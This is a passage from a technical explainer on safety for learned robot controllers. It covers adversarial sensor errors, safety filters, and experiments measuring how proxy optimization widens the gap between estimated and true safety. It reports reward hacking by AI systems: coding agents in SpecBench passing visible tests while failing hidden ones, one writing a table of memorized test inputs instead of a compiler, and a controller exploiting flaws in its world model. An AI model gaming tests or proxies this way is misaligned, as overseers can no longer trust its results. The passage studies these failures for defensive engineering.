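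Liu and colleagues then tested trained policies in simulation. In one task, a robot earned reward for running fast but had to obey a speed limit and stay between two boundaries. In the other, it earned reward for moving in a circle but had to stay inside a zone smaller than the circle. The limit was 5 violations per run. The experimenters added small errors to what the robot observed. They chose some at random, some to increase violations and some to increase reward, with the same maximum size for all three.

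| Task | Cost, no added error | Cost, random errors | Cost, errors chosen to raise cost | Cost, errors chosen to raise reward | Change in reward in the last case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, running | 0.2 | 16.7 | 184.0 | 184.1 | 561 to 625 |
| Drone, running | 0.0 | 20.5 | 79.0 | 78.8 | 346 to 359 |
| Four-legged robot, running | 1.3 | 2.2 | 65.6 | 120.7 | 703 to 714 |
| Car, circling | 1.3 | 29.6 | 38.6 | 89.2 | 447 to 296 |
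| Drone, circling | 4.6 | 14.3 | 24.1 | 20.0 | 707 to 122 |
| Four-legged robot, circling | 4.5 | 4.9 | 67.4 | 80.6 | 187 to 232 |

In the car's running task, chosen errors caused eleven times as many violations as random ones. Without added errors, the car's cost was well below the cost limit of 5, so the theorem does not describe it exactly. The car probably drove just under the speed limit, which incurs no cost, so small errors took it over the speed limit at nearly every step.

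The errors that raised the reward were still harmful, because no policy can earn more than the best permitted one without breaking the limit. They are also hard to notice, because engineers who monitor only the reward see the robot doing better than usual. The reward rose in four of the six tasks. In the other two, it fell by a third or more, which a monitor could have detected.

A chosen error can do less harm than a random one. Liu and colleagues also tested errors chosen to change the robot's actions as much as possible. For the circling car, these caused 4.9 violations, compared with 29.6 for random errors. The researchers suggest that such errors can keep a robot away from risky areas. The harm depends on what the other agent is trying to achieve as well as on how large an error it can introduce.

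Liu and colleagues also derive a limit on the harm. If an agent alters one observation by at most ε, the expected cost rises by at most

2LεC(p + γ/(1 − γ)),

where L is how sharply the policy's choice of action changes with its observation, C is the largest cost of a single step, p is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state at the next step, and γ is the discount factor, which gives later costs less weight. How often such errors occur by chance doesn't enter into it. But with the value of 0.995 that they used for γ, the last term is 199, so the bound is too loose to be useful unless the policy hardly reacts to what it observes.

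### Training on the worst errors

Adding random noise during training reduced the car's safety violations under random errors from 16.7 to 1.0, but the car still had about 184 when the errors were chosen to cause violations. When Liu and colleagues trained it on those chosen errors instead, its violations fell to almost zero under both kinds of chosen error, though it earned 10% less reward. The circling drone lost about half its reward, and some policies trained this way still exceeded the limit of 5 violations in testing.

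The protection also covers only errors no larger than those used in training. A policy that is safe under the worst error of size ε may not be safe under a larger one. More recent work often still assumes a bound on the size of the error. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), for example, assumes that the observed state stays within a fixed distance of the true one.

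Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue in *TCRL* that earlier defences also treat the error at each step as independent of the last, although an agent can make errors build up over time. Their method trains a policy against an estimate of the worst cost that linked errors could cause. They report safety costs up to 191 times lower than those of existing methods, but that figure comes from the most favourable comparison, and such a ratio can become very large when the lower cost is near zero. The paper defines the worst-case cost with a maximum, but its training formula has a minimum, which would give the best case and may be a misprint. A second part of the method makes rewards harder to predict, which helps only against an agent that learns from them.

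Training against a single opponent can also miss the worst case for safety. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) points out that the outside influence that lowers reward the most may not cause the most violations. An opponent that maximizes a weighted sum of lost reward and violations may therefore find the worst case for neither. For example, a delivery robot trained only against people who delay it could be unprepared for someone who wants it to hurry.

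### Opponents who exploit the policy itself

An opponent can exploit a robot by learning how it reacts, without affecting the robot's measurements. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, studied this in a game where two four-legged robots start at opposite ends of a small field and each tries to reach the other's end first. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Wu and colleagues first trained a safety filter against a simulated opponent that tried to make the robot fail. They then trained the playing policy with the filter in place and kept using the same filter afterwards.

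Their theorem assumes perfect filters, which block every unsafe action and no safe one. If two policies in the filtered game are in equilibrium, so that neither player can gain by changing policy, then neither can gain in the original game by switching to another safe policy. The theorem doesn't cover opponents willing to risk a fall or a collision.

With their learned filter, the robot avoided violations in only 90% of simulated games. It won 76.5% of its games, more than with any of the eight other methods they tested. Its strongest opponent's win rate was 11 percentage points higher than its own, compared with 54 to 75 points for the other methods. Some of these opponents had no filter, so the result does not depend entirely on opponents playing safely. But they all came from a fixed pool, and an opponent trained specifically to beat the finished policy might find weaknesses that these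 missed.

Adding the filter only after training worked less well. It raised the safe rates of the other policies by up to 22 points, but their win rates changed by at most 7 points and they remained easy to exploit. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies had not learned to work with the filter, so they kept proposing actions that it had to override.

The robot succeeded against a human in seven of ten trials as attacker and seven of ten as defender. The next-best method succeeded in five as attacker and six as defender, a difference of only one or two trials per role. Trackers on the robot and the human supplied both positions, so the human could feint but could not falsify the robot's estimate.

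### Relying less on the sensor

Engineers could also design the estimator to give less weight to its sensor. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019), in *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*, prove that this makes the estimator less sensitive to unexpected noise but also less accurate in normal conditions. They consider filters that move their prediction a fixed fraction of the way towards each reading. Of these, the Kalman filter has the smallest average squared error when the noise is as expected. If engineers accept a larger error, the least sensitive filter available to them is less sensitive than the Kalman filter.

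The corridor robot with the 0.21 m typical error shows the trade-off. Its Kalman filter uses K = 0.18.

| Spread of the sensor noise | Typical error with K = 0.18 | Typical error with K = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m, as expected | 0.21 m | 0.24 m |
| 1.0 m | 0.35 m | 0.31 m |
| 1.5 m | 0.49 m | 0.40 m |

The main theorem assumes that the system is linear and its old errors die away without new readings, that the noise is Gaussian, and that the engineers are wrong only about the noise's covariance. Al Makdah and colleagues also found the trade-off in a simulated vehicle that does not meet the first assumption, using non-Gaussian camera errors from simulated clear and rainy weather.

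They note that their measure of sensitivity averages over all possible errors and does not describe the worst case. This matters if another agent chooses the error. Suppose someone shifts every reading of the corridor robot's sensor by 1 m. After five readings, the estimate has moved by 0.63 m with K = 0.18 and by 0.41 m with K = 0.10. With either filter, it eventually moves by almost the full 1 m. Relying less on the sensor therefore slows the growth of the error but does not reduce its eventual size.

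### What each defence assumes

| Defence | What engineers have to assume | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sensors | the agent can falsify no more than a known number of them | extra hardware, and stops when the sensors disagree |
| Consistency checks | harmful readings differ enough from the prediction to raise an alarm | false alarms |
| Worst-case buffer | the largest error the agent can cause is known | the robot keeps farther away and may be unable to finish its task |
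| Limited access | the agent cannot get around the barrier | locks, secure connections and supervision |

Tan and colleagues' own filter relies on independent sensors. It finds every state consistent with the readings if at most a given number of sensors are false, then chooses a control that is safe for all of those states. Suppose a delivery robot measures distance with a camera and a laser, each accurate to within 0.1 m unless falsified, and at most one is false. If the camera reads 3.6 m and the laser 3.0 m, the robot can't tell which is false, so it has to allow for a distance as short as 2.9 m. If a third sensor reads 3.1 m, the camera must be the false one. With only two sensors, someone could still stop the robot by making one read too short.

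The drone had two copies of each of its four position and velocity measurements. With the new filter, it returned to the square and stayed inside under each of the four kinds of false reading tested. In the flights with a real drone, however, both copies came from the same estimate, and the experimenters altered one in software. The tests therefore show that the filter can handle contradictory data, but not that two physical sensors would be independent. The guarantee also requires a single control that is safe for every plausible state. When no such control existed, the drone received a command to stop moving.

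A consistency check compares each reading with the estimator's prediction and raises an alarm if they differ by more than a threshold. Stafström, Arnström and colleagues (2026), in *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks*, bound the estimation error that falsified readings can cause without raising an alarm. In their example, this bound is 19.37, compared with 1.22 in normal operation. A safety filter whose buffer covers only normal errors can therefore accept unsafe actions when sensor data is falsified. In their simulation, a buffer based on the larger bound kept the system safe, but also kept it much farther from the safety limit when nothing was wrong.

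Stafström and colleagues had set the threshold just high enough to avoid false alarms. In many of the systems they generated at random, lowering it by a quarter hardly increased false alarms. In the example, by their formula, this would reduce the bound only from 19.37 to about 15.8. Even a threshold of zero would leave it at about 5, because ordinary disturbances move the system and the falsified readings no longer help the estimator correct for them. They also redesigned the estimator to limit the effect of falsified readings. This usually raised the error bound in normal operation, a trade-off similar to the one between accuracy and sensitivity.

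No finite buffer is enough if old errors don't shrink on their own. A delivery robot that estimates its position from wheel turns between position readings has this problem, because nothing in its motion corrects an earlier error. A consistency check alone doesn't limit how far falsified readings could eventually move its estimate.

Limiting an agent's access reduces the largest error it can cause, which makes the other defences less burdensome. Engineers still have to justify the new limit on error, and testing known tricks is not enough. Even if mirrored tape causes errors of at most 1.2 m, the worker's next trick might cause a larger one. The camera's maximum range of, say, 10 m gives a limit that holds whatever he tries, but a robot with a 10 m buffer would hardly ever move. A second sensor that he can't reach or fool could provide a limit that is reliable and small enough to use.

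## Measuring whether the gap grows with optimization

A sensor that nobody can fool is also useful for testing. Engineers can use it to measure the safety gap while they make the planner search harder, and see whether the gap grows even if they don't know every kind of error the robot makes. The results apply only to the levels of search they try.

### How to run the test

The delivery robot's engineers could run the test in a hall laid out like the warehouse. (The robot's numbers are again illustrative.)

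1. They choose one setting that controls optimization pressure, such as the number of routes the planner scores, and keep everything else the same.
2. They measure true distances with tracking cameras on the ceiling. The planner, the filter and any training process never receive these measurements, and the robot can't block the cameras' view.
3. They raise the setting in multiples, for example 1, 3, 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 routes, and use the same layouts and starting points each time.
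4. At each setting, they record the average estimated margin, the average true margin, the 99th percentile of the gap, and the violation rate, which is the share of trips on which the true margin falls below zero.

Multiplying the number of routes at each step works better than adding a fixed number, because the gap often grows with the logarithm of the number of routes or more slowly. Going from 900 routes to 1,000 would barely change it. A single route gives a baseline because it involves no selection. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, suggests subtracting the baseline gap from later ones to distinguish an error that was present from the start from one that optimization amplifies.

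Engineers should also record how many trips the robot finishes, because a robot that never moves has a violation rate of zero. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) describes controllers that always reach their goal without a safety filter but can get stuck elsewhere with one.

If the setting affects only how many routes the planner ranks, the engineers can save most of the work by reusing one set of measurements. Technicians push the robot along 1,000 routes and record both margins for each. The engineers can then use this pool to calculate the average result of picking the best of n routes for every smaller n. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used the same method for answers from language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Next, the engineers let the robot drive some of the winning routes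 by itself. If the gap is larger than the one they calculated from the pool, the robot's own actions are adding to it.

### Four shapes

The table shows four possible results, with invented averages in metres. Each cell gives the estimated margin and then the true margin.

| Result | 10 routes | 100 routes | 1,000 routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat gap | 2.0, 1.4 | 2.9, 2.3 | 3.6, 3.0 |
| Growing gap, true margin still rising | 1.7, 1.4 | 2.8, 2.2 | 3.6, 2.9 |
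| True margin turns down | 1.7, 1.4 | 2.8, 1.6 | 3.7, 0.9 |
| Sudden jump | 1.7, 1.4 | 2.5, 2.2 | 5.0, −0.2 |

A flat gap often means that the search isn't selecting for the error, as when the software overstates every distance by 0.6 m. Wahi points out that a proxy equal to the goal plus a constant ranks every option correctly, so picking the best of more options does no harm. But a safety filter is still wrong by 0.6 m at every setting and needs a buffer of that size. The gap can also be flat because the planner already finds the largest error the software can make, or because another agent does the searching, as with the worker's mirrored tape, which works whether the planner scores ten routes or a thousand.

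With normally distributed noise, the gap grows while the true margin keeps rising. The gap can also grow while the true outcome stays the same. Wahi reports a case in which a change to an AI system's prompt raised the share of its explanations that passed an automated judge from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary. The score became much less informative, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. Engineers should therefore check the true margin and the violation rate before concluding that a growing gap is harmful.

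Several mechanisms can make the true margin start to fall. The search may reach places where the software is inaccurate, which is extremal Goodhart. Selection on noise can also be enough by itself if the errors have heavy tails or differ in size between routes. If a policy learns to turn its camera aside as training continues, the resulting fall is causal Goodhart. People can also cause a fall if they start to interfere only once the robots are fast enough to annoy them.

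A sudden jump in the gap suggests a change of regime, such as the first route past a glass wall or a trick that a policy has just learned. It could also mean that someone began tampering with the trolleys halfway through the test. Results at lower settings may not predict a jump. Engineers who find one should repeat the lower settings to check that nothing else has changed, then test the values in between.

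Because each shape has several possible causes, engineers still need the three questions about other agents, sampling and location to choose a remedy.

### A game that was easier in simulation

*World Models* (2018) gives an early and often cited example of such a gap. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a small controller to play a video game in which monsters throw fireballs across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. The controller practised only inside a world model, which had learned from 10,000 recorded games played with random moves. They tested it in 100 real games. They repeated the training and testing at several temperature settings, which control how random the model's predictions are.

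| Temperature | Score in the world model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random moves scored 210 in the real game, so training at the two lowest temperatures gave no improvement over them. In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting or made fireballs disappear.

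The table compares temperatures, which change the proxy but not how strongly the controller is optimized, so it doesn't measure the effect of optimization pressure. At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters failed to shoot whatever the controller did. Almost any controller would have scored well, so that gap could have arisen without exploitation. Ha and Schmidhuber did not report a baseline score for random moves inside the world model, which would have shown how much of each gap training added.

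### Curves for reward models

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of optimization. They studied reward models, which are networks trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true or "gold" reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on most of these labels to serve as proxies. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, either by picking the highest-scored of n answers or by reinforcement learning.

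They measured pressure by the KL divergence between the optimized system's answers and the original system's. For the best of n answers, this is log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is its square root, the gold reward followed

R = d(α − βd) for the best of n, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α sets how fast the reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly it bends down later. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If the peak comes at 20 answers, the system still has 89% of its peak gain at 100 answers, and an experimenter could mistake the small drop for noise. The gain is gone at about 9,700 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results well for up to 60,000.

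Gao, Schulman and Hilton interpret their results using Manheim and Garrabrant's categories. Normal or tightly bounded noise would make the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy but never fall, so they attribute the difference between the two initial slopes to regressional effects. They expect extremal effects to cause most of the downturn, as the answers move away from those the proxy was trained on. They expect causal effects to resemble regressional ones. Adversarial effects could break the trend, but they consider their models too weak to produce them. The curves alone can't establish all of this, and they acknowledge that other noise distributions could also produce a downturn.

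Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training data also helped. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n selection for a similar improvement, so the same divergence can reflect different amounts of optimization pressure in the two methods. Similarly, a robot that is safe with 1,000 routes per decision may not be safe after 1,000 training steps, so engineers need a separate sweep for each setting.

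### Why the true reward can turn down

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often optimizing a proxy harder eventually lowers the true reward. They generated small decision problems, such as grid mazes, and gave each a true reward and a series of imperfect proxies. As they increased the optimization pressure, the true reward ended below an earlier peak in 19.3% of cases. That figure depends on how they generated the problems and is not an estimate for real robots.

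Their explanation is geometric. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. These numbers are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. A reward function corresponds to a direction in this space, and policies farther in that direction receive more reward.

Training on the proxy moves the point roughly in the proxy's direction. Inside the solid, this also raises the true reward as long as the angle between the two directions is less than 90°. When the point reaches a face, it has to slide along that face, which can reduce the true reward. Suppose the proxy points straight up and the true reward points 60° to the right of it. Each unit of upward movement adds 1 to the proxy and 0.5 to the true reward. If the point then meets a face that leans 45° to the left, each unit of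 movement up the face adds 0.71 to the proxy but subtracts 0.26 from the true reward.

Engineers who know that the angle is at most θ can therefore stop training early, when the proxy's gain per unit of movement falls below sin θ times its gain in the proxy's own direction. For 60°, the threshold is 0.87, so training would stop at the face that leans 45°. It would continue along a face that leans only 20°, where the proxy gains 0.94 per unit and the true reward still gains 0.17.

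In the experiments, the rule prevented every downturn. It also lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops optimization as soon as the reward could start to fall under any reward function within the angle θ. If the real angle is larger than θ, the rule may not help at all. An engineer therefore has to justify θ, just as a safety filter's designer has to justify the error bound δ.

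The geometry also shows how a software update could suddenly lower the true reward. In a small example, a modest change in the proxy's direction moved the policy that scored best on the proxy from one corner of the solid to another, where the true reward was lower. Retraining a robot's camera software changes the proxy in a similar way, so the results of a sweep run before the update may no longer apply.

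### Sweeps since 2024

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. A simple quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the downturn is better established than the exact formula.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) asked in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* how much optimization a given amount of data can support. They used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000. For each proxy, they increased the number of candidate answers up to 8,192 and recorded the highest gold reward. It grew roughly with √log M, which rises by only 40% as M goes from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well, but M and √M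 fitted much worse.

They recommend letting the KL divergence grow with log M, where M is the amount of data. For best-of-n selection, ten times as much data would then support about ten times as many candidates. The improvement they prove achievable is smaller, with √M in place of M, and would support only about three times as many.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap in long programming tasks rather than in reward models. It gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could run visible tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked combinations of the same features. The gap is the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones. One agent wrote a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs instead of a compiler.

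More search did not remove the gap. The gap's 90th percentile stayed high and often rose with further steps, even under a search strategy whose typical gap stayed fairly flat. The ranking of strategies differed between agents. Always keeping the candidate with the best visible score gave one agent its largest gap, but another agent did better with this strategy than with a more elaborate tree search.

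Zhao and colleagues call every positive gap between the visible and hidden pass rates reward hacking, but a gap could also arise because combining features is harder than building them one at a time. Weaker models had larger gaps, which could reflect a lack of skill as well as shortcuts. Changes during the search are better evidence about optimization than the size of the gap, but their plot of the gap at each step does not show whether the hidden pass rate fell or only rose more slowly than the visible one.

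Writers also disagree about how general the downturn is. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites a result that a rise followed by a fall is inevitable for a broad class of methods that select among a model's outputs. Wahi's summary of research on such methods lists four possible patterns: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, an immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement. An engineer therefore can't assume that the rest of a sweep will follow the trend of its first few steps.

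These sweeps all measure rewards or test scores. The planner-weight experiment with chairs is a closer example of the gap between a robot's estimated and true surroundings, but it had only two settings.

### Training a policy behind a filter

Policies are often trained with a safety filter in place, and training then searches for whatever earns the most reward with that filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, this is safe and does not reduce final performance. The filter must be perfect, meaning that it never lets the system leave the largest set of states from which it can stay safe and never changes an action that keeps the system in that set. Training must always start inside that set, the environment and rewards must not change over time, and the rewards must be bounded.

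The system then stays safe during training, whatever actions the policy proposes. The filter replaces unsafe proposals with safe actions and leaves safe proposals alone, so the policy can still choose the best safe action and final performance is as good as possible. A learning algorithm that would converge without the filter also converges with it, provided that it still explores enough.

Oh and colleagues tested this with a simulated car. One filter checked each proposal by simulating the fallback policy afterwards to see whether the car could still come almost to a stop. It allowed no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. Another filter, which relied on a learned safety value, allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred with two unfiltered training methods. With either filter, the car earned at least as much reward as with the unfiltered methods.

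The perfect filter in the theorem acts on the true state. A filter that uses x̂ instead can accept an unsafe action whenever the safety gap is large enough, so learning is no longer guaranteed to be safe. The convergence result can still hold if the estimation error depends only on the current state, because the robot and its faulty filter then still form an unchanging environment. A good learning algorithm finds the policy with the highest reward in that environment, and that policy may exploit the filter's mistakes.

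Suppose the delivery robot earns 10 points for taking a narrow gap and 7 for going the long way round. The gap is unsafe, so a perfect filter would always send the robot the long way. But the camera software overstates the clearance when the robot approaches at a slant, and the filter lets it through. If the robot hits something on 20% of these trips and earns nothing when it does, the slanted approach earns 8 points on average. Training therefore favours that approach, as it would at any collision rate below 30%. If collisions don't reduce the reward, training favours it at any collision rate.

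A buffer based on a valid error bound makes learning safe again. But the filter then also rejects some safe actions, so the policy can be no better than the best one the stricter filter allows. The claim that filtering doesn't reduce performance therefore no longer holds.

### Running the policy without its filter

A policy can learn to depend on its filter. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained policies to steer a simulated robot past obstacles to a goal. Some trained with a filter, some with a penalty for unsafe proposals, and some with both or neither. The penalty was larger when a proposal broke the barrier condition or was further from the filter's correction. The table shows how often each policy reached the goal in 1,000 random environments.

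| Training | With the filter in use | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Penalty only | not reported | 91.9% |
| Neither | not reported | 51.4% |

These are success rates, which may differ from collision rates because a robot can also fail by running out of time. With the filter in use, the difference between 98.8% and 99.0% is two environments and could easily be chance. Without the filter, the policy trained with only the filter did worse than the one trained without it, because the filter had corrected its unsafe actions and it had never needed to learn which ones they were.

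The two policies that look equally good with the filter could therefore differ greatly in how often estimation errors let unsafe actions through. Suppose the filter relies on x̂ and mistakenly accepts 1% of unsafe proposals, independently each time. A policy that makes one unsafe proposal per trip gets an unsafe action through on 1% of trips, but a policy that makes 50 gets at least one through on 39%. Engineers can count how often the filter intervenes at different training steps, and also run the policy without the filter in simulation, where a crash does no damage. If interventions become more frequent as training continues, the robot's safety increasingly depends on the filter's estimates.

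Yang and colleagues computed the penalty from exact positions in their navigation simulation. The penalty would help less if the engineers computed it from x̂ as well, because a penalty based on the camera's estimate would miss the same slanted approach that the filter misses.

### How many trials are enough

If the probability of a violation is p, the probability of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest violation rate compatible with seeing no violations at 95% confidence, which is about 3/n.

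| Trials without a violation | 95% upper limit on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Each limit applies only to the optimization pressure at which the engineers ran the trials. A thousand clean trips with 10 routes per decision give no upper limit on the violation rate with 1,000 routes. If the engineers run 100 clean trips at each of ten settings and want 95% confidence that all ten limits hold, each limit rises from 3.0% to about 5.2%.

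The trials also have to be independent and representative. Engineers learn little about other shelves from a thousand trips past the same shelf in the same light. Time steps within one trip aren't independent trials, because an error in one image often persists in the next.

Detecting a rise in a low violation rate takes many trials. If the true rate rises from 1% to 2% between two settings, engineers need about 2,300 trips at each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They can detect a change in the margins sooner, because every trip provides a measurement even when nothing goes wrong. A fall in the average true margin from 0.9 to 0.5 m may be obvious after a few dozen trips. Measuring the largest gaps takes longer, because engineers need about 300 trips to be 95% sure that the largest gap they saw is at least as large as the 99th percentile.

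### How the test can mislead

The measurement of the true state may share the estimator's faults. A laser beam can pass through clean glass, so a laser aimed at the lobby's glass wall may measure the distance to the chair behind it, just as the camera software does, and the recorded gap would be zero. A floor plan would reveal the error. Gao and colleagues note a similar limit in their experiment, which measures how far a proxy departs from the gold reward model but not how far that model departs from what people want.

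Averages can hide the most important failures. If the software misses an obstacle on 1% of trips and overstates the margin by 5 m each time, the average gap grows by only 5 cm. The 99th percentile may barely reflect these trips, so engineers should also examine the largest gaps one by one.

Stopping the sweep too early is risky because a planner that scores few routes seldom comes across a rare error such as a missed obstacle. Engineers should continue the sweep beyond the setting they intend to use, and then run the planner in service only at settings they have tested.

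Choosing the setting with the best test result is also subject to the optimizer's curse. Aouad and colleagues picked the best number of candidates for each proxy using the same 128 prompts on which they reported its gold reward, so the peak rewards they reported may be slightly too high. Engineers can avoid this by testing the chosen setting again on new layouts. They also need new layouts after each redesign, because a robot repeatedly adjusted to pass in one hall may be safe only there.
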